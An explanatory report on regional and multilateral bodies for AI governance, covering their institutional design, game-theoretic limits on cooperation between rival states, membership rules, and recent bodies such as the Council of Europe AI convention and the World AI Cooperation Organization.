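# Regional Multilateral Bodies for AI Governance: Their Design and the Limits Set by Rivalry Among Members

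## What regional bodies are and why states want them for AI

A regional body is a standing organisation or forum whose members come mainly from one part of the world. Examples include the European Union, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Governments set up most of these bodies to handle trade, security or human rights, and over the past decade they have added artificial intelligence to the agenda. Governments use the bodies to write rules and guidance for AI, to train officials, and in some cases to share the money and computing power that AI development needs. How much a body can do depends on its design and on how well its members get along. Neighbouring states are often rivals, so a government deciding what to hand over to a regional body has to consider what its neighbours might do with it.

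### How an intergovernmental body works

An intergovernmental body has states as its members. Governments normally create one by signing a treaty or charter and then ratifying it at home. This text defines the body's membership and its mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. Ministers or heads of government make decisions in a council, under voting rules that range from unanimity to weighted majorities. Between meetings, a permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepares papers, convenes experts and tracks members' commitments. Some bodies collect fixed contributions from members, while others rely on voluntary grants, which give donors considerable influence over what the staff work on.

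Scholars call this kind of cooperation multilateralism. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the classic definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under "generalised" principles, meaning rules that cover a whole class of actions so that states don't have to negotiate each case separately. Companies and campaign groups now take part in many AI meetings, but Natorski finds that states still control the agenda, the negotiation and the follow-up.

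A council can adopt binding or voluntary measures. Binding law creates enforceable duties. The EU's AI Act, the main example in this field, applies directly to companies, and regulators can fine those that break it. A treaty is also binding, but only on the states that ratify it. Voluntary guidance, or "soft law", creates no such duties, so a company in Southeast Asia that ignores ASEAN's AI guide faces no penalty under it. Most international commitments on AI are voluntary. Treaties are slow, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged them impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

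Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI instruments and institutions on how much of this machinery supports them, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act got all five points and the Council of Europe's AI convention four, while ASEAN's guide and the African Union's AI strategy got two each. The African Union itself has a founding treaty, a permanent staff and a budget, so the strategy's low score probably means that little of that machinery serves it. The researchers relied on their own judgement and have not yet tested whether other coders would agree.

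### The main regional bodies

The European Union's 27 member states have given it the power to make law that overrides their own. The Council of Europe is a separate, larger organisation that works mainly through human rights treaties. It opened its AI convention to countries outside Europe.

The African Union has 55 member states with about 1.3 billion people, and it adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. ASEAN has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in 2025 and works by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. Its AI guide covers only Southeast Asia. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) points out that Asia as a whole has no counterpart to the African strategy.

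Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a looser body, a forum where 21 "economies" around the Pacific make non-binding commitments on trade and growth. The United States and China both belong. China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) in 2001, chiefly to cooperate on security. India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus joined later.

### Overlap without hierarchy

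These bodies form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, writing about rules for plant genetic resources. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that AI governance fits the description. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, describes a variety of young and partly overlapping arrangements.

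Indonesia, for example, belongs to ASEAN, APEC, the G20 group of major economies, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency). All five have issued statements or guidance on AI. If two of these texts conflict, no court or council decides which takes precedence, so Indonesian officials choose which to follow.

The Carnegie Endowment sees advantages in spreading AI governance across several institutions. The institutions can divide the work, and governments can choose the membership that suits the problem, a wide one for access to AI and a narrow one for sensitive security work. Governments can also begin without a treaty. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* goes further and calls attempts to consolidate AI governance in one institution premature. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and forum shopping, in which a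 government that dislikes one body's decision turns to another or founds a rival. The Carnegie paper expects this particularly between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China. A regional body therefore has to compete for its members' attention, and a member that loses an argument there can usually turn to another body.

### The case for acting regionally

Eleven governments can reach agreement more easily than 193. Louisa Tomar, who works on digital policy at the Center for International Private Enterprise, observes in the *Diplomatic Courier* (2026) that global talks have produced principles but few enforceable rules. The most recent example is the AI Impact Summit in India, which ended in more voluntary commitments. Tomar argues that a region can do better because its members share markets. A small firm that meets one set of rules for a whole region spends less on compliance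 and can plan for a larger market. Neighbours can also write rules that suit their own languages and labour markets. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for the savings.

The point about labour markets has some merit, though. ASEAN reports that micro-enterprises, many of them informal, employ about 117 million people in the region, more than formal firms do. A rule written for employers with legal departments will miss most of these workers. It is normal in Southeast Asia for a street vendor's loan to depend on an AI credit score in a payment app, and officials there have more reason to plan for this than negotiators in Geneva do.

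States also want regional bodies so that they can pool resources. Developing a language model takes data, skilled staff and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). A country with a small budget and a language few foreigners speak may struggle to assemble all of these alone. ASEAN's science ministers argued in 2024 that cooperating on large language models would speed up innovation suited to local languages and cultures.

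Governments also hope to get better terms from outside suppliers as a group than they would individually. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, describe how ASEAN deals with several powers at once. In 2024 it agreed with the United States to work on compatible governance frameworks, "noted" China's global AI initiative without endorsing it, and signed a statement with India on skills and infrastructure. The reasoning is that a country gives a foreign power leverage if all its critical systems run on that power's AI, and that a region with three potential partners is harder to pressure. African governments have collectively asked the EU for training and for access to its expertise on data sharing. It is unclear how much this achieves in practice. Turobov and colleagues infer ASEAN's influence from joint statements, which ministers can sign without any supplier changing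 its prices or contracts.

### The case against

Having fewer parties helps little if two of them will not trust each other with information. Regional bodies are by nature made up of neighboring states, which have more to quarrel over than distant ones. India and Pakistan, both members of the SCO since 2017, exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Thailand and Cambodia, both in ASEAN, fought along their border that July.

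The second difficulty is that most regions have no leading AI developer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, advanced AI systems and chips are developed in a handful of countries. A frontier model, one among the most capable at the time, now usually comes from a company in the United States or China. Of the six bodies above, APEC includes both countries, the SCO includes China, and the other four include neither. The African Union can advise its members on how to buy and use such models, but it has no authority over the companies that train them. The EU has some influence over foreign developers because it sets conditions for selling in its market. This works because the market is large and the law is binding, a combination few other regions have.

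Separate regional rules can also split the world market. A developer that complies with EU rules may have to start again for Southeast Asia and again for Africa. One ASEAN rulebook would still be simpler than eleven national laws, though it would add a set of rules if the alternative were a single global standard. Since nobody is close to a global standard, the comparison with national laws seems more relevant for now. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* offers a partial remedy, which is to connect instruments without making them identical. Its example is linking the G7 Hiroshima process's reporting framework for AI developers to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. A developer might then reuse much of one report for the other.

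Experience with data protection suggests that such links form slowly when one side insists on its own model. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it finds "adequate". According to Turobov and colleagues, after seven years under its data protection regulation, the EU had made 16 such decisions, covering 25 countries.

### The Cambridge study of 327 documents

*Pragmatic pluralism* is also the most detailed attempt to find out whether regional forums are drifting apart on AI. Turobov and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, collected 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The G20 is not a regional body, but they included it to see how non-Western and Global South governments shape global standards when they lead. Such governments held its rotating presidency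 for most of the years from 2016 to 2024. A large language model helped with the first round of coding, which sorted the material by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed the final themes themselves, and drew a network linking each forum to the themes that came up at least eight times in its documents.

Ten themes passed that threshold in all four forums. They include digital transformation, education and skills, work and labour, gender equality, and climate policy. Five more, among them cybersecurity and data governance, passed it in three. The authors' main claim concerns the tools that forums propose for these shared problems. The tools differ, but the authors hold that they do the same job, and they call this functional equivalence. Their examples for two problems are these:

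| Forum | Against biased AI systems | For transparency |
|---|---|---|
| APEC | Supervised trials ("regulatory sandboxes") and pilot policies | Careful deliberation by policymakers, with humans in charge |
| ASEAN | Safeguards that deployers put in place | Telling people when AI plays a part in a decision |
| African Union | Closing economic, gender and rural-urban gaps | Fit with African culture and aspirations |
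| G20 | Training data from many languages and cultures | Adherence to shared, non-binding principles |

If the claim holds, governments could judge a partner's law by whether it protects people as well as their own does, rather than by whether it looks like their own. A follow-up, *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), extends the analysis to 1,041 documents, adding the United Nations, NATO and other bodies, and again reports convergence. Turobov expects the convergence to last because it grows out of common problems and does not depend on diplomatic goodwill.

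The shared themes are weak evidence of agreement. The researchers chose documents about AI, so "transformative AI" and "AI strategy and policy" were likely to appear in every set, and "digital transformation" can cover almost anything a ministry does. The positions on data are more informative. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely, while the African Union and, as Turobov and colleagues read it, ASEAN want more local control. The researchers concede that no single framework could accommodate both positions, yet they call them functionally equivalent because each solves a problem its members have. By that standard, almost any two policies would be equivalent. Seven ASEAN members also belong to APEC, so the same governments have endorsed both views, which suggests that the documents reflect the purpose of the meeting at least as much as the policies of the states attending it.

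Other researchers have read similar material and found division. Guey and colleagues scored how strongly each instrument stresses certain values, from 0 to 1, and computed

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The EU's AI Act scored −2, ASEAN's guide 0 and the African Union's strategy +1.5. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares countries, finds no convergence on a shared baseline of protection. It also reports that governments agree more easily on the mechanisms of AI governance than on its purpose, which is nearly the reverse of the Cambridge result. Part of this difference must come from what each team counted, since comparing broad topics tends to show agreement, while comparing emphasis or legal force tends to show differences.

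This coding cannot show whether the governance works. Turobov and colleagues respond to the objection that voluntary frameworks lack enforcement by arguing that building capacity is itself the enforcement. A country without trained staff cannot run complex safety checks whatever the law says, so rules that arrive with training may get better compliance than strict ones that exist only on paper. That is plausible, but a communiqué cannot confirm it, because ministers write communiqués to display agreement and can do so even during a serious dispute. At a G20 meeting in 2023, digital ministers adopted a text on the digital economy in which they also "reiterated" the opposing national positions they had taken at the UN Security Council. To test the argument about capacity, someone would have to find out whether companies in Laos or Vietnam do tell people when an AI system has helped to refuse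 them a loan, and whether those people can get the decision changed.

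## Why rival states hold back from cooperation that would benefit both

Governments give up little when they sign a joint statement, but a regional body becomes harder to run when it asks members to make concessions and trust a rival to do the same. Governments often refuse such arrangements even when both sides would benefit. They may fear that the rival will cheat, or that it will gain more than they do. They may not want its inspectors looking around, or a dispute about something else, such as a border, may get in the way. These obstacles call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, inspectors reassure a state that fears cheating, but they also see things their hosts want to hide.

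Suppose two neighbouring states run their power grids on much the same software, and each uses AI tools to search it for security flaws. They agree to report every flaw to each other so that both can repair it. But either could keep the most serious flaws secret for an attack on the other's grid.

### Fear of cheating

In this table the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The units are arbitrary.

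| | B reports | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by withholding, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B reports and 1 instead of 0 if B withholds. B faces the same choice, so in a single round both withhold and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had reported. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

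Neighbours deal with each other for decades, and a state that expects to benefit from an agreement next year has a reason not to wreck it now. Let R be the payoff when both report (3), T the payoff for withholding while the other reports (5), and P the payoff when both withhold (1). Each state values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff today, with d between 0 and 1. If a state withholds, its partner finds out with probability q in that round. Discovery ends the agreement for good, and both states get P in every later round.

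A state that always reports gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). A state that withholds once and then goes back to reporting gets T now. After that it gets P for ever if its partner has found out, and R for ever if not. Reporting is at least as good when

R/(1−d) ≥ T + d[qP + (1−q)R]/(1−d)

Multiplying both sides by 1−d and collecting terms gives dq(R−P) ≥ (1−d)(T−R), so cooperation holds if

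q ≥ (1−d)(T−R) / (d(R−P))

With a discount factor of d = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. Withholding gains a state an extra 2 immediately, but if it is discovered, it loses 2 in every later round, and those losses are worth 8 today. A one-in-four chance of losing 8 cancels the certain gain of 2. Cheating repeatedly doesn't leave a state better off either, because a state that has got away with it once faces the same choice in the next round.

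Less patient governments need better detection of cheating to sustain cooperation. At d = 0.5 detection must be certain, and below that even certain detection is not enough. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) uses this minimum discount factor to measure how serious an enforcement problem is. It puts technical standards at the easy end, since a state gains nothing by departing from a standard that everyone else uses. Much of what regional bodies now do on AI, such as agreeing on common terms, is probably easy in this sense, but sharing information about flaws in a power grid is much harder.

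### Relative gains

Some states would reject a good agreement, even if they were sure their partner would honour it, because the partner might gain more. Grieco (1988) made this objection in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* to scholars who expected international institutions to overcome the fear of cheating. Realists such as Grieco see states as competing for security with no authority above them to protect them. A state in that position worries that a partner's economic or technical lead today may become a military one later.

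Suppose each state in the game subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual reporting is now worth 1.5 instead of 3, and mutual withholding 0.5 instead of 1. Successful cheating is still worth 5, because the rival gets nothing. The immediate gain from cheating rises to 3.5, while discovery lowers the cheater's payoff by only 1 per round, a loss worth 4 today. The threshold is therefore 3.5/4, or 0.875, so monitoring has to catch seven violations in eight instead of one in four. If each state subtracted 55% of its rival's payoff, even certain detection would not be enough to deter cheating.

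Unequal gains make cooperation even harder. Suppose the agreement gave A 2 and B 4. A would value it at 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 0.5 it gets with no agreement, so it would refuse outright even though the agreement would double its own payoff.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that the argument about relative gains holds mainly when there are only two states, because one state's relative loss is then the other's gain. In a larger group, two states that cooperate can both move ahead of the rest, and a state that refuses every deal in which its partner gains slightly more will fall behind all the others. In Snidal's model, relative gains have less effect when more than two states compete, though they can still influence who cooperates with whom when a few states matter far more than the rest.

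Snidal's reasoning seems encouraging for regional bodies, most of which have ten members or more, but it depends on states comparing themselves with many others. Some states watch one neighbouring rival above all. In the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the presence of eight other members may do little to ease India's worries about what Pakistan gains from a joint project. The reasoning seems more likely to hold in ASEAN, where most members have no single overriding rival.

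### Secrets exposed by inspection

Fear of cheating cannot be the only reason states rarely agree to limit their arms, because they could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows that with good enough monitoring, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat. Each side would see a violation at once and could respond just as it would have done with no deal, and until then both would save the cost of arming. Yet in 2016 states spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their armed forces.

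Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals forgo arms agreements that would benefit both because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector checking a base for banned weapons may also find out how to attack it, or recruit an informer there. In their model, one state can arm and another can monitor it, and an agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, it must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement will work.

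The flaw-sharing game can include a simple version of this burden if inspection lowers each side's original payoff by 1 per round for as long as the agreement lasts. Mutual reporting is then worth 2, and cheating 4, because a cheater still has to host the inspectors. Mutual withholding stays at 1, since inspections stop when the agreement collapses. Cheating still brings an extra 2 at once, but a state that is caught now loses only 1 per round, equivalent to 4 today, so the threshold probability of detection rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If inspection instead lowers payoffs by 1.5, even certain detection is only just enough, although both states would still be better off with the agreement than without it. Combining the inspection burden of 1 with the relative-gains calculation gives a threshold of 1.75, and cooperation fails because no probability can exceed 1.

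Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each navy could count by spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, and the superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk to their secrets was small.

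The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off was sometimes severe in each setting, but there were other obstacles too, so the figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. Their evidence is strongest where the same governments agreed on one weapon but not another, as with the interwar navies and air forces, because general hostility can't explain the difference.

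The problem may be worse for regional rivals. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to reconcile with security when forces are relatively small, as in South Asia or the Middle East. A country with a few dozen missiles has more to fear from an inspector who learns where they are than a country with thousands does.

AI makes cooperation harder because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments want to limit the weapon without losing the civilian product. In the power grid example, the same AI tool can find flaws to repair or to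 exploit. To check that A had reported everything, B would have to search the files of A's security agency, which A would never allow. Governments also object to inspections that could expose commercial secrets. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, the United States rejected a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information.

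### Disputes imported from other issues

An agreement can also fail because the two sides fall out over something else, even while both are keeping to it. A clear recent example is New START, the 2011 treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their nuclear weapons. Neither country was disputing the warhead limits, but Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason for the suspension. Both governments said they would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers, but each had lost much of its ability to check whether the other was complying.

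The war in Ukraine was probably not the only cause. Inspections had already stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the treaty's joint commission had not met since October 2021, four months before the invasion. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes arms control as already precarious before the war, with several other treaties abandoned.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a more mixed case. The United States withdrew in 2018, partly because it thought the nuclear limits were too weak and partly because the deal did not address Iran's missiles or its role in Middle Eastern conflicts. Inspectors found that Iran kept to the terms at first, even after the withdrawal.

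In the game, such disputes make states give less weight to future cooperation. Suppose that in every round there is a one-in-four chance that an unrelated quarrel ends the agreement. A state then weighs the next round of cooperation at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and with the original payoffs the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. If the chance of a quarrel is above 37.5%, even perfect monitoring is not enough. Each state has less to lose by cheating because it doubts that the agreement will last, even though the gains from cheating and the ease of monitoring haven't changed.

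States sometimes link issues on purpose. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of an American government that might give in to domestic pressure for tariffs on European wine if it didn't expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. Linking the two gives each side more to lose by cheating on either, but it also creates what they call a risk of unravelling, because a failure on one issue can end cooperation on the others. A regional body that covers trade, borders and AI has more ways to punish a member that breaks its AI commitments, but a border clash is also more likely to stop its AI work.

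### What the game leaves out

The assumption that discovery always ends cooperation is doubtful. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Better inspectors would not help a government that is unwilling to act on their findings. If A acts on only half of the violations it discovers, B's risk of punishment is half of q, and the probability of detection needed in the basic game doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

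Honest states also never come under suspicion in the game, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, but real monitoring produces false alarms. If each round carried a 5% chance of a false alarm, and every alarm ended the agreement, two honest states would more likely than not have lost it after 14 rounds. More forgiving rules would make it last longer, but they would also reduce the punishment for real cheating. The game also errs in the opposite direction, because a state whose partner withholds flaws gets 0 instead of 3 and might well notice the difference without inspectors, particularly if it suffers a power outage.

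In the repeated game, a cheater gains for only one round. With AI, a government might hope to turn a short period of secret work into a lasting lead, which would weaken the threat to end cooperation later. Coe and Vaynman's model does allow for this, because a state that succeeds in arming keeps the advantage.

The game also treats each state as a single decision-maker whose preferences never change. Vaynman's more recent book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible by making them uncertain about the future. The game allows only one agreement, so A and B have nothing to bargain over, whereas real governments have to settle how to divide the burdens and benefits. Koremenos and colleagues, drawing on James Fearon, point out that governments bargain harder when the result will bind them for longer, so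 a high d can make an agreement harder to reach even though it makes the agreement easier to keep.

### Matching the design to the problem

Koremenos and colleagues argue that governments deliberately design international bodies to deal with problems like these. They look at five features: who belongs, which issues the body covers, how far it centralises tasks such as collecting information, who controls decisions, and how easily members can adjust the rules. They use game theory to derive 16 conjectures about how each feature should vary with the problem. Invited scholars then compared the conjectures with real institutions in eight case studies, on subjects from air travel to prisoners of war. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) collects the results.

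| Feature | Expectation | Result in the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Narrower when members are more tempted to cheat | Contradicted in all three that addressed it |
| Membership | Wider when members disagree over how to share gains | Supported in three, once with a qualification |
| Scope | Wider when members are more tempted to cheat | Supported in the one that addressed it |
| Centralisation | Greater when members cannot see what others do | Supported in two, doubtful in a third |
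| Control | Stronger vetoes when consequences are hard to foresee | Supported in both |
| Flexibility | Greater when consequences are hard to foresee | Supported in all five |

The two expectations about membership can conflict. A body should be small if its members are tempted to cheat, but large if they compare their gains, partly for the reason Snidal gave. Rival neighbours often have both problems. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using a different design feature to address each. For instance, a body might keep the group that shares information about flaws small, and cover more issues so that it can offer the member that gains least some other benefit, such as time on a shared computer.

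The expectation that states will keep a group small when members are tempted to cheat has held up poorly, for reasons that matter to rival states. International bodies rarely expel anyone, so the threat of exclusion is weak. Leaving out the likely offender can also defeat the purpose of an agreement. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany would not help the Dutch.

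Nearly 70% of findings strongly supported the conjectures, and about 11% strongly contradicted them. *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (Duffield 2003) gives reasons to discount these figures. Nine of the 16 conjectures were each addressed by two or fewer case studies, and Duffield counts at most two or three studies that could test the theory systematically.

Duffield's main criticism is that Koremenos and colleagues take the temptation to cheat and the fight over how to divide the gains as given, when both depend on what states want, how powerful they are and what they believe. A powerful state can compensate others for accepting the design it prefers. Governments may also use an existing body because it already exists, even if it suits the problem badly. Koremenos and Snidal (2003), in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time*, replied that they had deliberately limited the project to explicit,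 observable arrangements. That is a fair answer to complaints about the project's scope, but it largely fails to address the objection about power.

Research on regional bodies gives some support to Duffield's side. Jetschke observes in *Do Regional Organizations Travel?* that the Economic Community of West African States and the Caribbean Community look like the European Union, and attributes this to the spread of European ideas. Lenz and Burilkov (2017) likewise find in *Institutional pioneers in world politics* that the EU's creation and development affected how institutions elsewhere evolved. Copying a design that has worked before can be sensible, but an observer can infer little about the problems a region's members face from a council or court borrowed from the EU.

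Membership also seems to depend on politics. Davis (2025) argues in *Who Joins the Club?* that joining an international organisation depends less on technical qualifications than on alignment with powerful states. In *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, Allison Carnegie sees a possible tension for leading states between keeping rivals out for security reasons and letting them in. In the power-grid example, excluding B would keep A's secrets safer, but B could keep collecting flaws to use in an attack.

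## Who may join

The founders of a regional body have to settle its membership early, because every later rule must suit the states that belong. They can admit the states in a given area, those that share certain values, those with a certain technical capability, or any state that wishes to join. Most bodies combine two or more of these tests. The EU, for instance, admits only European states, expects applicants to be democracies, and requires every existing member to approve them.

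### Geography

A geographical rule admits neighbours whether or not they get along, so Thailand and Cambodia are both members of ASEAN. It excludes distant states, which for most regions include both leading AI powers, the United States and China. The rule's main advantage is stable membership, because a country's location does not change, whereas a government that turns authoritarian can lose its place in a group of democracies. Stable membership does not by itself create trust between neighbours, and commitments tend to stay shallow where members' interests differ.

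Regional bodies rarely admit a state on location alone. Under ASEAN's charter, a new member must lie in Southeast Asia, and all the existing members must recognise it as a state and agree to admit it. Timor-Leste applied in 2011 and joined in 2025.

### Shared values

A regional body that requires shared values can admit distant states with similar politics and exclude a neighbour. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, defines itself by human rights and its members' shared democratic values. Governments in such a group can agree on limits to surveillance that an authoritarian neighbour would refuse. They may also trust one another more easily, since courts and a free press make broken promises harder to hide. However, the requirement may exclude the states whose conduct worries members most.

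The Council of Europe shows how far a body can base participation on values rather than geography. It expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Two years later, it opened its AI convention for signature by countries outside Europe, including the United States. According to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024), 57 countries negotiated the text, including 11 from outside the 46-member Council. The Council's Secretary General called the convention "an open treaty with a potentially global reach", as JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reported.

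The accession rules that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted restrict which non-members may join its AI convention. The 11 non-members that took part in the drafting may sign and ratify it, just as members may. Any other state must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited by the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of the Council's member governments. The Committee needs the consent of every party to the convention before it can invite a state, so a single party can keep a newcomer out. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values", and the unanimity rule lets the existing parties judge which states qualify.

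The convention also lets the other parties restrict a state's part in their meetings if the Council expels that state for seriously violating the Council's principles. This can reduce the state's influence, but the state remains bound by the treaty unless it withdraws. The drafters probably wanted this clause because of Russia's expulsion.

Admitting more countries seems to have made the Council of Europe's AI convention somewhat less demanding. The convention leaves out national defence. Parties must apply it to their own public authorities, but for private companies they may choose between applying its principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The EU's AI Act gives governments no such choice over companies. The wider membership explains only part of this difference, because the Council of Europe, unlike the EU, cannot legislate for its members.

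### Technical capability

Founders can instead select states that have something to contribute, such as chip factories, computing centres or staff who can test advanced models. This rule can admit capable rivals, but it excludes countries that mainly use AI made elsewhere, which could include nearly every country in Africa or Southeast Asia. Commitments can be quite specific because each member is able to do what it promises. Trust may be harder to establish, since states with the same capability often compete.

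Membership in the Chip 4 group depended on both chipmaking capability and political alignment. The United States proposed the group in 2022 to make semiconductor supply more secure, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as the other participants. Taiwan manufactures advanced chips, Japan makes equipment for chip factories, and South Korea is a leading producer of the fast memory that AI systems need. The group excluded China despite its large chip industry. An opinion piece in Taiwan News reports little policy coordination since 2022 and attributes this to political tensions among the members and pressure from China, but does not show which mattered more.

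The same article says the three Asian participants are competing to become the leading AI power after the United States and China, which gives each a reason to keep its rules light. Japan's AI plan, adopted in December 2025, prioritizes rapid deployment. Taiwan's AI law imposes few hard obligations. South Korea has the only binding framework of the three, and even it gives companies at least a year before penalties apply. These cases suggest that democracies with strong technology industries can still be reluctant to accept limits that might help one another's companies.

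### When members dispute who is a state

Taiwan would qualify under a membership test based on East Asian geography, democratic values or technical capability, but a formal intergovernmental body would still have difficulty admitting it. Japan and South Korea have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and China claims it as its territory. Taiwan News warns that a formal body of the Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments would invite coercion from Beijing. Opening a body to "any state" would not solve the problem, because the members would first have to agree that Taiwan is a state.

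APEC avoids the question of statehood by calling its members "economies", which lets Taiwan take part alongside China as "Chinese Taipei". This arrangement suits a forum with non-binding commitments, but it would be harder to use for a treaty that gave inspectors access to computing centres or required members to recognise each other's laws.

The Taiwan News article proposes working through the semi-official channels that Japan and South Korea already use with Taiwan. Officials, companies and researchers would hold a yearly dialogue, rotating among Taipei, Tokyo and Seoul. Technical groups could then draft common standards for advanced models and a way of reporting serious AI incidents across borders, while pairs of governments ran joint projects. This is a sensible way to exchange testing methods, but it would not give any of the three a binding promise, so a new government could drop it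 without breaking a treaty.

Admitting a disputed state can also drive out an existing member. Morocco left the Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, in 1984 because the organisation had seated the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara, and did not return until 2017. An African AI body with the same members would have lacked one of the continent's larger economies for those 33 years because of a territorial dispute unrelated to technology.

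### Open admission and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, invites any state to join and has members from Asia, Africa, Europe and the Americas. It is not a regional body, but many of its members also belong to regional bodies, which now have to compete with it for officials' time.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Ten are African and twelve are Asian, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and the others include three Latin American states (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela), Russia, Serbia and Belarus. Eight more governments, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed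 two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). On 18 November, Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Russia's government had also accepted the agreement.

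What these countries have agreed to is less clear. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and "global governance" on AI. The RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, gives slightly more detail in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), which lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

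None of these announcements includes the text of the agreement. The ratification decision, which appears in full in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no treaty attached. Neither the decision nor the announcements specify how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force, how members will vote, who will pay, or whether a new applicant needs the founders' approval. China's invitation is open, but the legal rule for joining may be stricter.

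States can decline an open invitation, which leaves gaps in membership. The announcements list no G7 government as a member. India has also stayed out. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) points to India's tensions with China and its technology partnerships with the United States, but cites no official explanation from New Delhi.

India is the only member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) that has not signed the WAICO agreement. China can therefore discuss AI in WAICO with all its other SCO partners, including Pakistan, without India's consent. The SCO itself has issued a statement without India. Staying out lets India avoid endorsing a Chinese project, but India will have no vote on WAICO's standards if they spread among its neighbours.

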